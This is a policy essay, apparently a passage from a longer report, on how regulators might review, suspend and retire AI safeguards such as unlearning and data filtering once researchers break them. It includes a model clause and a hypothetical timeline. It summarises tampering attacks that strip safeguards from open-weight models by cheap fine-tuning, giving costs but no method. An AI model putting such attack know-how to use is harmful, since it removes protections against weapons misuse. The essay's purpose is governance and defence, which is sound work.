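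Aviation relies on events when it approves software tools. Aircraft makers use these tools to write and check flight software, and a checking tool that misses an error could let it reach an aircraft. Makers therefore "qualify" the tools, which LDRA, a vendor in this field, describes as making sure that the risk of a tool error affecting safety is acceptably low. The standard for this is DO-330, RTCA's *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (2011). In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells applicants to meet the standard's objectives where they apply.

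Software doesn't wear out, so age alone is no reason to doubt a qualified tool. The reason for doubt is that something has changed since the tool passed. DO-330 distinguishes three cases, as Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains:

- **Nothing has changed.** The maker can use the tool again without requalifying it.
- **Only the operating environment has changed.** The maker can avoid requalification by showing that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. If it can't show this, the approval lapses.
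- **The tool has changed.** The maker has to requalify it, but only for the properties the change affects.

A change of any size requires requalification if, and only if, it affects whether the tool's output still supports the safety case.

Zietsman applies the idea to documents that govern AI systems, such as the written instructions a company gives an AI agent. Each document would list the events that end its validity, set a maximum time between reviews, and name the person responsible for starting a review. Such documents now stay valid by default, but Zietsman wants whoever relies on one to have to show that it still holds. Zietsman finds no AI governance instrument that requires this. The EU Code comes fairly close because a company must reassess its framework when its safeguards weaken, but the framework stays in force during the reassessment.

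An approved safety technique could work the same way. A new attack would count as a change in the environment, and developers who wanted to keep using the technique would have to show that it withstands the attack. But a developer may never hear about an attack that outsiders published, whereas an aircraft maker usually knows when it has changed its own tools. A rule for AI therefore needs both triggers. An event such as a new attack would start a reassessment quickly, and a set date would start one even if everyone had missed the event.

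### A procedure for retiring benchmarks

The nearest thing to a worked-out retirement procedure in AI concerns benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, set out when and how to stop using one. By "deprecate" they mean that people should no longer use the benchmark on current or future models, which is closer to what NIST calls disallowed. They give seven reasons for doing so:

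- **Saturation:** models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer separate them.
- **Contamination:** models have memorised the questions.
- **Statistical bias:** a model can score well by exploiting a lopsided set of answers.
- **Annotation errors:** too many of the official answers are wrong. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined in MMLU, a widely used test.
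- **Task obsolescence:** the task no longer matters, such as unscrambling words as a test of reasoning.
- **Invalidated assumptions:** the test asks a model to find one fact in a long text, for example, when real users need it to combine several.
- **Semantic drift:** the meaning of the task or its labels has changed.

These reasons also apply to safety techniques, because the evidence against a technique usually comes from a benchmark. The WMDP biology questions had a statistical bias of this kind, since longer answers were more likely to be correct. A regulator that retires a technique because of a faulty test has misjudged the test.

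The procedure has three steps. First, reviewers assess the benchmark. They regularly check scores and published criticism, ask users for their views, and decide whether to retire all or part of it. They then write a report with their reasons, a timetable, any alternatives, and advice on how to interpret old results. Finally, they notify users, preferably through the channels that first published the benchmark, and mark it clearly in catalogues, much as journals mark retracted papers.

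San Joaquin and colleagues expect AI companies and benchmark developers to resist retiring benchmarks. A company has little reason to give up a benchmark that makes its models look good, and a change would disrupt league tables and cast doubt on past claims. Developers may want to protect their reputations and the tools they built around the benchmark. Their framework therefore lets government agencies, industry bodies and public-interest groups publish their own lists of retired benchmarks. Anyone who objects should have a contact person, a timeline for an answer and the chance to propose a partial retirement instead. A board of independent experts would also review decisions.

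Retiring a safety technique would probably meet more resistance than retiring a benchmark. Evaluators can run a new benchmark on an existing model immediately, but a developer that loses its approved data filter may have to train a new model. The framework also sets no numerical thresholds. San Joaquin and colleagues want the criteria to develop through precedent, like case law. That works better for researchers choosing a test than for a company that needs to know whether its product is legal.

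### What should a finding include?

DO-178C, aviation's main standard for flight software, also offers a useful general test. According to Zietsman, it requires evidence to demonstrate the property it is cited for, pass review by someone other than its producer, and agree with related records. By these criteria, the TamperBench results count against refusal training but wouldn't be enough to retire an unlearning method.

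A second team should repeat the result, mainly to catch mistakes such as test questions that slipped into the fine-tuning data, since one successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. Replication need not take long. When cryptography researchers published two files with the same SHA-1 hash, anyone could confirm the collision in seconds. AI researchers can make their results nearly as easy to check by releasing the attack code for an open-weight model.

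Test results change with the size of the model. DETER's advantage over document filtering, for example, grew with model size. A success or failure in a small model may therefore not carry over to a large one. A regulator should want at least one test on a model roughly as large as those developers release, or tests at several sizes that show a clear trend.

Evidence that researchers broke a safeguard should also include the computing cost, data, number of attempts and expertise required, because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. The regulator can compare these figures with what it expected when it approved the technique. If it approved a method on evidence that an attack would cost $1 million, and a team then carries one out for $5,000, the method has failed even though it still slows some people down.

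The last requirement is a control, which for a large model could mean training a second model from scratch. Few university teams can afford that, so the regulator could also accept Deeb and Roger's cheaper design, which retrains a model on some facts and tests it on unrelated ones.

### The cost of being wrong

A regulator that retires a working technique forces developers to spend money on replacing it and may push them towards something worse. If it keeps a technique that has failed, developers go on releasing models that are less safe than they look.

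In an invented example, keeping a failed technique causes $200 million of harm on average, and withdrawing a sound one costs developers $30 million. The regulator can also deprecate the technique. A mistaken warning of this kind costs $5 million, and a justified one prevents half of the harm. If *p* is the chance that the technique has failed, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

- keep: 200*p*
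- deprecate: 100*p* + 5(1 − *p*)
- withdraw: 30(1 − *p*)

Suppose the regulator initially thinks there is a 4% chance that the technique has failed, which is odds of 1 to 24. Then a paper reports a successful attack. If such a paper is four times as likely to appear when the technique has failed as when it is sound, the odds rise to 4 to 24, a chance of 14.3%. When a second, independent team confirms the result, the odds quadruple again, to 16 to 24, or 40%.

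| Evidence | Chance of failure | Keep | Deprecate | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4% | **$8.0m** | $8.8m | $28.8m |
| One paper | 14.3% | $28.6m | **$18.6m** | $25.7m |
| Two independent teams | 40% | $80.0m | $43.0m | **$18.0m** |

With these numbers, the regulator should deprecate the technique after the first paper and withdraw it after the second. It should withdraw the technique whenever the chance of failure is above 20%. If it couldn't deprecate, it would do better to withdraw the technique after the first paper, so deprecation protects sound techniques from hasty withdrawal. The second paper is much weaker evidence if it comes from the same team as the first or reuses its code.

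The threshold depends heavily on how people use the model. Suppose the model runs only on the company's servers, where other protections reduce the harm from a failed technique to $20 million. The regulator should then withdraw the technique only if the chance of failure is above about 71%. This is a good reason to copy NIST's practice of giving each use its own status.

Nobody can precisely estimate the harm from withdrawing a technique's approval by mistake or from withdrawing it too late, least of all for rare catastrophes. But for open-weight models, delay is the worse error whatever the exact figures, because a regulator can restore an approval but can't recall weights that developers have already released.

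### A bad implementation or a bad method?

Heartbleed, a bug discovered in 2014 in the OpenSSL library, let attackers read a server's memory, including keys and passwords. The ciphers that OpenSSL used were still sound, so the remedy was to fix the software. Wang's attack on SHA-1, by contrast, applied to every correct implementation of the function.

AI researchers can more easily confuse the failure of one version of a technique with the failure of the technique itself. When one version of data filtering proved ineffective on gpt-oss, the filter may have missed too much. *Deep Ignorance* showed that a different filter could work much better. The regulator should therefore reject the filter used on gpt-oss and keep data filtering on the list. The evidence against current unlearning is broader, covering several methods and coming from several teams. A useful check is whether a competent team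 gets the same failure when it follows the published instructions on another model.

The regulator also has to decide how broadly to define the method it is retiring. If it retires only RMU, a developer can change a setting, rename the result and keep using it, but retiring all unlearning may rule out a future version that works. One solution is to retire the specific methods that failed and, once several related methods have failed for the same reason, to make developers prove that any new variant is different. This would follow DO-330, which requires the applicant to show that an old approval still applies.

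### Who should decide?

**A standards agency** such as NIST has public procedures and nothing to sell, and it can change a technique's status for everyone at once. It is slow, although old equipment caused much of the delay in cryptography. It would also need specialists who can judge a tampering test, and enough independence to reject advice from a powerful source. NIST lacked that independence when it standardized Dual_EC_DRBG.

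**An AI security institute**, a government body that tests advanced models, could repeat an attack within weeks. The US version is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. But an institute may rely on developers' goodwill for early access to models, which makes it awkward to rule against them. If it works closely with intelligence agencies, it may also be unable to publish its reasons.

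**An expert panel** can be more independent of both government and companies, and can meet quickly when a technique fails. But few people know this field well, and many of them have developed a technique of their own. Casper and O'Brien, for example, led both a major overview of open-weight safeguards and the *Deep Ignorance* work on filtering. A panel would want their expertise, but they shouldn't cast the deciding vote on data filtering.

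**Industry** has the most information and can act fastest on its own products, but it also has the most to lose from admitting a failure. Some companies may have the opposite incentive. A firm that sells data filtering would gain if unlearning lost its approval, and a large developer that can afford to retrain might welcome the end of a cheap method that smaller competitors depend on. A rival's evidence can still be correct, and rivals have good reason to look for flaws that the developer would ignore. The regulator should accept findings from anyone, require whoever submits them to declare their interests, and have a team with no stake in the outcome repeat the attack.

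Splitting the work seems better than giving it all to one body. A security institute could run the tests, a standards agency could decide and publish each technique's status, and a panel could hear appeals. Companies would supply evidence but not vote. A split process would take longer than letting the institute decide alone, so the agency should be able to deprecate a technique provisionally during testing.

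### When researchers can't publish

Retiring a failed technique depends on researchers publishing failures. Outside teams could make the case against unlearning because they were able to download models, attack other people's methods and report the results. In December 2026, a dispute over cryptography showed how retirement works when much of the evidence is secret.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three AI companies told the US government their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had reportedly not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

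A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to see significant findings before anyone else. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements.

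Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* notes that the government's public warning of 2 December did not specify which systems were affected or what the companies had found. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They defended the testing, saying that early discovery gives defenders time, and didn't mention a pause in their statement.

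The statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who a day earlier had distinguished disclosing flaws from researching them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a flaw in a deployed system, since its owners need time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article states, but many cryptographers without such an interest would probably agree with her.

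OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more sympathetic to the government and said that it was right to decide who sees such work and when. There is a case for this, because organisations need years to replace their encryption, while an attacker could use a published method at once. But one of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

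Vague warnings leave people guessing about what, if anything, has failed. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST promised a faster timetable for deprecating older algorithms but named none of them. The experts who knew the details had apparently agreed to keep them secret, and risked losing access if they spoke. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken, while the former NSA official Rob Joyce thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian worries that organisations will take down important systems by rushing their upgrades.

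A retirement notice has to name the technique, the affected uses and what people should do instead, or nobody can act on it. The regulator can leave the details of the attack out of the notice, keep them confidential for a while and give them to an independent team to check.

There is often less to hide about a flaw in an AI safeguard, since ordinary fine-tuning defeats most current unlearning. A long period of secrecy would also achieve less, because nobody can repair copies that have already been downloaded. A few weeks of secrecy might give hosting platforms time to restrict an affected model. After that, secrecy mainly lets other developers release more models that rely on the broken technique.

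## How could review, expiry and replacement be written into a rule?

An agency can retire a failed technique only if the law gives it that power. The law also determines what happens if the agency does nothing, which matters because officials often miss review dates.

### If officials do nothing

Suppose a statute accepts an unlearning method as proof that a developer has dealt with a model's hazardous knowledge. Researchers then break the method, but the officials in charge are busy with other work. Whether developers can still rely on it depends on which legal instrument the drafters chose.

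| Instrument | How it works | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | An agency must re-examine the rule by a date or after an event | The technique stays approved |
| Sunset clause on the whole rule | The rule lapses on a date unless someone renews it | The technique loses its approval, but developers no longer have any duty |
| Sunset clause on the approval | Only the technique's approval lapses | The technique loses its approval, and the duty remains |
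| Separate list | The statute sets the duty, and an agency lists accepted techniques and can amend the list | The technique stays approved |
| Fixed reference | The rule adopts one edition of an outside standard | The technique stays approved, even if the standard's publisher has dropped it |
| Changing reference | The rule adopts whichever edition is current | The technique loses its approval once the publisher drops it |

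A sunset clause that ends the whole rule gives developers who dislike the rule a reason to delay its renewal. If the clause ends only the approval of a technique, developers who use that technique lose from delay, so they have a reason to submit new evidence to the agency before the approval lapses.

A separate list is easier to change than a statute, but someone still has to change it. In 1990 Congress put a list of 189 hazardous air pollutants into the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, and let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) amend it. Anyone may petition for a change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026), the EPA has since removed four substances and added one. It added the solvent 1-bromopropane in 2022, more than eleven years after the first petition, although the Act gives it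 18 months to answer a petition. The list may have changed so little partly because Congress chose it well, but this case shows that a right to petition doesn't guarantee a prompt decision.

### Fixed and changing references

Drafters can also borrow a standard that someone else maintains. US federal agencies do this through incorporation by reference, which makes an outside publication binding without reprinting it. Under Title 1, Part 51 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), this covers only the approved edition, not later revisions. The current online text (eCFR) requires the rule to state the publication's title, date and edition. To adopt a new edition, the agency has to publish a notice and amend its regulation.

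For example, an AI rule might adopt the 2027 edition of a standards body's list, which accepts an unlearning method. If the body drops the method in 2028, developers can still rely on the 2027 edition until the agency amends the rule. Outdated password advice survived in other organisations' rules in much the same way. Under Part 51, an agency's own publications are also presumed unsuitable for incorporation, so a regulator that wanted its own binding list would normally have to put it in the regulation itself.

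A fixed reference lets people see exactly what binds them. It also avoids a constitutional problem, because an agency that automatically adopted future editions of a private group's standard would be letting that group change the law. US courts allow Congress to delegate rule-making to an agency if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but they are more wary of delegation to private bodies. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy scheme that relies on a private company's calculations, partly because the federal regulator keeps the final say. An AI rule could similarly give the agency perhaps 30 days to confirm or reject an outside body's withdrawal of a technique.

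A rule can refer to an outside standard that is updated over time and allow a grace period for adopting each update, as Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 does. The Act gives businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. When the publisher revises a framework, businesses have a year to conform to the new version.

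Choi argues in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* that lawmakers place too much faith in such references. NIST's recent frameworks for software and AI avoid concrete measures and allow a wide range of practices, so a firm may be able to conform without becoming much safer. NIST used to write formal standards for federal computing, but it estimated that each took an average of three years, or five when it worked with an outside industry group, and it has since withdrawn nearly all of them. A rule that refers to an outside standard therefore also needs a provision for when the publisher withdraws that standard without replacing it.

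### A presumption that the EU can withdraw

The EU separates the duty from the technique more clearly. According to the European Ombudsman, many EU product laws since 1985 have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which recognised European bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it complies with the law, a safe harbour known as the "presumption of conformity".

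The presumption can also end. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, in the text consolidated by the European Union (2024), a member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard doesn't fully meet the requirements it is meant to cover. After consulting experts, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the listing. It publishes its decision and, if necessary, asks the standards body to revise the standard. A restricted listing resembles NIST's practice of approving an algorithm for some uses only. If the Commission withdraws the listing, manufacturers must still meet the essential requirements but have to show in another way that they do.

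This objection system would be a good model for AI if it worked faster. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) calls it "too long, cumbersome and inefficient". Harmonised standards take six years on average to produce, and most of those now listed are over five years old. Researchers can't file a formal objection themselves, so they would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to file one.

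In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the regulation. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, a commentary from the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) writes that the present system has adapted too little to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. The Commission expects its changes to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, according to *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Parliament and the member states still have to approve the changes. Even four years is several times longer than the TAR and RepNoise safeguards lasted before outsiders defeated them.

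The proposal also clarifies the use of "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt when a harmonised standard isn't ready. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* recommends reserving them for well-defined exceptional cases and adding safeguards to make the drafting open and inclusive. That caution is reasonable for permanent rules, but the sudden failure of the only accepted technique would be a good example of an exceptional case.

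#### Updating the AI Act's codes

Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, a code of practice is an interim measure. Companies can rely on a code to show that they meet their duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, and only complying with the standard gives them a presumption of conformity. The AI Office and a board of member-state representatives must regularly check whether codes are achieving their objectives, but the Act sets no date for revising them.

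The Commission can give a code general validity throughout the EU through an implementing act, a kind of secondary legislation. But the Act's article on codes contains no procedure for removing a single technique from a code. If a future code accepted unlearning as sufficient, the Office would have to get the code revised or wait for a standard to replace it.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare how several governments can update their AI rules. They find that none of the mechanisms, including the AI Act's, specifies what information should lead to a change. They think this may be an advantage, because nobody can list every relevant event in advance. This is a stronger objection to a rule that lists events and fixes the outcome than to one that lists events and only requires a review. A drafter could list a few events that always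 require the agency to respond, let it respond to others, and leave the final decision to the agency.

### Eight-year reviews of air pollution standards

The Clean Air Act requires regular reviews of pollution-control technology. For large industrial sources of toxic air pollution, the EPA sets limits at least as strict as what the best-performing plants already achieve (the best 12% in an industry with 30 or more plants). Plants can use various methods to meet the limits. At least every eight years, the EPA must check whether better practices or equipment have become available and revise each standard if necessary.

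The EPA has often missed its review deadlines. By November 2021, reviews were overdue for 93 of the 169 industries that needed them, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022). Almost half of the overdue reviews were more than five years late. The EPA had started work on only 28 of the 93.

These reviews take 34 to 74 months when they cover both technology and health risks, mainly because agencies must collect data, analyse risks, draft the rule and answer public comments. The longest would take up more than three-quarters of the eight-year interval. Reviews that cover only technology should be quicker.

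E&E News reports that the EPA branch in charge had fewer than 100 staff and its budget had fallen by almost a quarter in a decade. The delays extend beyond these reviews. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, examined more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines and found that the EPA had missed 84% of those with fixed dates, by an average of 4.3 years.

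The deadlines still had some effect because outsiders could enforce them. For example, Concerned Citizens of St. John (2021) and two other groups sued to force overdue reviews of plants that make polymers and resins. Of the 28 late reviews under way in November 2021, the EPA had begun 25 because of court orders, legal settlements or its inspector general's recommendations. An AI rule with a review date should also specify who can sue if the regulator misses it.

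Reviews scheduled only by date can miss important new evidence. The EPA had new estimates of the cancer risk from two chemicals, chloroprene and ethylene oxide, but hadn't used those estimates in its reviews of many industries that emit the chemicals. The Intercept (2021) reports that the agency's inspector general recommended timely reviews "when new or updated risk information becomes available". New evidence would then trigger a review, in addition to those on the eight-year cycle.

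A review can also be too narrow. In *Louisiana Environmental Action v. EPA*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the EPA must consider every listed toxic pollutant an industry emits, including those it has never limited. Similarly, an AI regulator reviewing a safeguard should consider attacks that nobody had thought of when it approved the safeguard.

### Best available techniques

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 covers large factories, power stations and farms. Officials, industry and environmental groups compare the techniques in use in each sector and describe the "best available" ones in a reference document. A technique counts as available only if firms can use it at an industrial scale and a reasonable cost. The document also describes "emerging" techniques, which are promising but not ready. That label would also suit distillation after unlearning or DETER.

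The binding part is a range of emission levels that plants can achieve with the best techniques. Local authorities use these levels to set limits in each plant's permit, but may not prescribe a particular technology. If a better filter comes on the market, a plant can install it without waiting for an amendment to the directive.

The EU aims to update each document within eight years, and authorities then have four years to bring existing plants' permits into line. An improvement can therefore take twelve years to reach a plant even if everyone is on time. For large power stations, the first document appeared in 2006, its revision led to binding conclusions in 2017, and existing plants had until 2021 to comply. Negotiations and rebuilding equipment took up much of that time. An AI regulator could avoid some of this delay because developers have less equipment to replace, but it would still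 need a quicker way to act on a sudden failure.

### A model clause

The following clause combines an outcome, a list of techniques and an expiry date for each approval. The amounts and periods are only illustrative.

1. The purpose of this rule is to prevent published model weights from giving people cheap help with biological weapons. A developer may publish a model's weights only if an attacker with public data and $5,000 of computing could not raise its score on the regulator's test of hazardous biology above the permitted limit.
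2. The regulator keeps a public list that marks each technique as accepted, deprecated, suspended or disallowed for each use. Every model must pass a tampering test before release. If a developer uses an accepted technique, the regulator's standard test is enough. Otherwise, the developer must also pay independent evaluators to design attacks on its method.
3. An acceptance expires after 24 months unless the regulator renews it and publishes new test results.
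4. Anyone may report that a technique has failed. Within 14 days the regulator must publish an answer. If the evidence is credible, it must deprecate the technique and ask an independent team to repeat the attack.
5. If that team succeeds, the regulator must suspend the technique for the affected uses within five working days. It then has six months to restore or disallow it. If it does neither, the technique becomes disallowed.
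6. A developer may finish training a model that relies on a suspended technique, but must treat the technique as unlisted when it tests the model for release. A service that runs on the developer's own servers has 12 months to replace a disallowed technique.
7. If no accepted technique remains, the outcome in the first paragraph still applies. A developer that cannot achieve it must keep the weights private.
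8. When the regulator suspends a technique, any developer partway through releasing a model that relies on it must stop official downloads within two working days and notify the websites that host copies.
9. Any government rule or contract that cites the list refers to the current version.

The second paragraph requires everyone to run a test, which avoids the loophole in HIPAA's choice between two methods. Under the fifth, the regulator's failure to act counts against the technique. This is harsh on a developer whose method is sound, but for open-weight models delay is the worse mistake. The seventh is stricter than NIST was about its older key-establishment methods, because an AI developer without a replacement can still run the model on its own servers.

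The hardest figure to choose is the attacker's budget. If Maiwald and colleagues are right that undoing data filtering can cost less than $100, even the best current technique would fail a test with a $5,000 budget whenever suitable text was public. A developer could then publish only models that stayed below the limit after tampering, perhaps because they were too small to be much help. A $50 budget would permit many more releases but offer little protection. The choice of budget would therefore largely determine how much open release is allowed, and the regulator should explain why it chose to allow that much.

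The fast suspension would also need a clear legal basis. In the United States, the statute would have to let the regulator change a technique's status by order, with a prompt hearing for anyone who objects. Otherwise the regulator might have to amend its regulation for each suspension, which usually requires inviting public comments first.

### How the clause would work, month by month

Blankout is a hypothetical unlearning method. On 1 January 2028 the regulator accepts it for open-weight models, based on evidence that an attacker would have to spend $20,000 to restore the removed knowledge. The acceptance is due to expire on 1 January 2030. In March 2029 a university team finds a cheaper attack.

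| Date | Event | Blankout's status for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2029 | The team restores 85% of the lost accuracy for $600. The same training gives a control model only 15%. The team reports the result to the regulator. | Accepted |
| 15 March | The regulator publishes its answer, warns developers and sends the attack code to an independent team. | Deprecated |
| 9 April | The independent team has repeated the attack on a different model, and the regulator acts on the result. | Suspended |
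| 11 April | A developer that has published the smaller of two models stops its official downloads and cancels the release of the larger one. | Suspended |
| May | Another developer finishes training a model with Blankout. It fails the tests for unlisted methods, so the developer offers it only through its own servers. | Suspended |
| June | Blankout's inventors blame a badly chosen setting and submit a corrected version. | Suspended |
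| August | The corrected version survives the original attack, but evaluators defeat it for $2,000. | Suspended |
| 20 September | The regulator rejects the corrected version and publishes its reasons. | Disallowed |
| November | The second developer publishes a smaller model that stays below the permitted limit even after tampering. | Disallowed |

If the regulator also disallows Blankout on 20 September for services on developers' own servers, the developers have until 20 September 2030 to replace it. The regulator might reasonably keep Blankout for those services as an extra layer.

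Suppose developers publish an average of two models a month that rely on Blankout. Under the clause, they would release about three between the university team's report and the suspension. If the rule had only a two-year review, the regulator wouldn't look at Blankout again until January 2030, and developers would have released 20 by then. If the regulator then took as long as the EPA takes for a full review of risk and technology, the number would be between 88 and 168.

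The timetable assumes that the regulator has money, staff and an independent team ready to start. Without them, it could miss the 14-day deadline as easily as the EPA missed its eight-year ones. The sunset guards against this, because Blankout's acceptance would end in January 2030 even if the regulator had not read the report.

### Do sunset clauses remove too much or too little?

A sunset clause can end a protection that nobody decided to end. A legislature may be too deadlocked or busy to renew a rule, and firms that dislike the rule need only delay its renewal. If the EPA's standards had lapsed when their reviews fell due, 55% of the industries on its list would have had no standard in November 2021. That figure probably overstates the danger, since the threat of a lapse might have made the EPA work faster. But a legislature shouldn't take that risk with a rule meant to prevent catastrophes.

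The opposite complaint is that renewal becomes routine. Regulation 1025/2012 gives the Commission a five-year power to update certain annexes. The power is "tacitly extended" for another five years each time, unless Parliament or the member states' Council objects at least three months before the period ends. The Commission had to report on the power before the first period ended, but since then it has been much like a permanent power with a regular chance to object. The AI Act, as passed, uses the same formula for the Commission's powers to amend parts of the Act.

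The model clause avoids the first problem because only approvals expire. It addresses the second by requiring new test results, although a determined regulator could still repeat an old test and renew everything. The law could require each renewal to include tests against the strongest attacks published since the last one and a response to any evidence outsiders have submitted.

A rule can also set a provision to expire when a specified event occurs. The European Parliament's summary of a recent proposal describes a power to adopt common specifications that would end when the revised standardisation law takes effect. A regulator could similarly accept a stopgap technique until it accepts a more durable one. The stopgap's acceptance would also need a final date, in case the better technique never arrived. Triple DES, also a stopgap, remained in use for decades.

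### The burden on small developers

Frequent changes to the list could favour large companies. A large laboratory can assign staff to follow the changes, but a company with ten employees may not learn of a suspension until its product is almost ready. Large companies might also have more influence over what goes on the list, because the Commission's evaluation found that smaller firms often lack the resources and skills to take part effectively in setting standards.

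A regulator could reduce the burden by making ordinary changes on two fixed dates a year and using the fast procedure only when a technique has failed. It could publish the standard test as free software and lend small firms the computing power to run it. It could also require the developer of an original model to pass on any notice to companies that have told the developer they are building on the model's weights.

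However, small firms shouldn't rely only on the original developer's test. A firm that adapts an unlearned model for customer service could accidentally undo the safeguard, even with harmless data. If the firm publishes the new weights, it has to do some retesting. A firm that only runs the model on its own servers could reasonably do less.

### Would a performance test be enough?

Some people would drop the list of required techniques altogether. If every model has to pass a tampering test instead, a model that relies on a broken technique should fail, and developers can use whatever works. The regulator then has no techniques to retire. EU law already takes a similar approach in places. When the Commission identifies outside technical specifications for use in public procurement, Regulation 1025/2012 requires them to focus on performance instead of design "whenever possible".

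The early history of the Clean Air Act shows the risk of relying on outcomes alone. From 1970 the EPA had to set limits for toxic pollutants that would protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". For some carcinogens it could find no risk-free level, and by 1990 it had completed standards for only seven pollutants. Congress then told it to base standards first on what the best-performing plants could achieve, and to assess the remaining health risk within eight years. By 2022 the EPA had set standards for almost all of the 169 industries.

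The comparison isn't exact, because the EPA had to work out a safe level for each substance, whereas an AI regulator could choose one test and apply it to every model. But deciding how much hazardous knowledge is acceptable would be similarly difficult. Congress didn't fully solve the problem, since 14 of the 93 overdue reviews in 2021 included the assessment of health risk.

Tests also become outdated, as other benchmarks do, and new models may be dangerous in ways the questions don't cover. Computing gets cheaper as well. If the cost of an attack halves every year, a safeguard that costs $20,000 to break today will cost $5,000 to break in two years. A test with a fixed dollar budget reflects this because evaluators can afford more training steps each year, while a test with a fixed number of steps doesn't.

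Even a dollar budget doesn't help with attacks that evaluators don't know about. Blankout would have passed its standard test in February 2029, because the test didn't yet include the attack that broke it in March. A regulator with only a performance test would have kept approving Blankout models until someone changed the test. The test would need the same provisions as a technique, including an event trigger, a quick way to add an attack and an expiry date.

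Developers can also see a warning on the list before they pay for training, whereas their final tampering test comes afterwards. A small firm can learn from the list that others have broken a method, without paying for its own tests.

On the other hand, a list can't show whether a developer applied a technique properly. A filter may miss important documents, or unlearning may fail on a larger model. Permission to publish a model's weights should therefore depend on the test result, and the list should mainly help the developer choose a method and determine how much extra testing is needed. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, an approved technique and occasional checks might be enough, because the developer can still replace a safeguard that fails.
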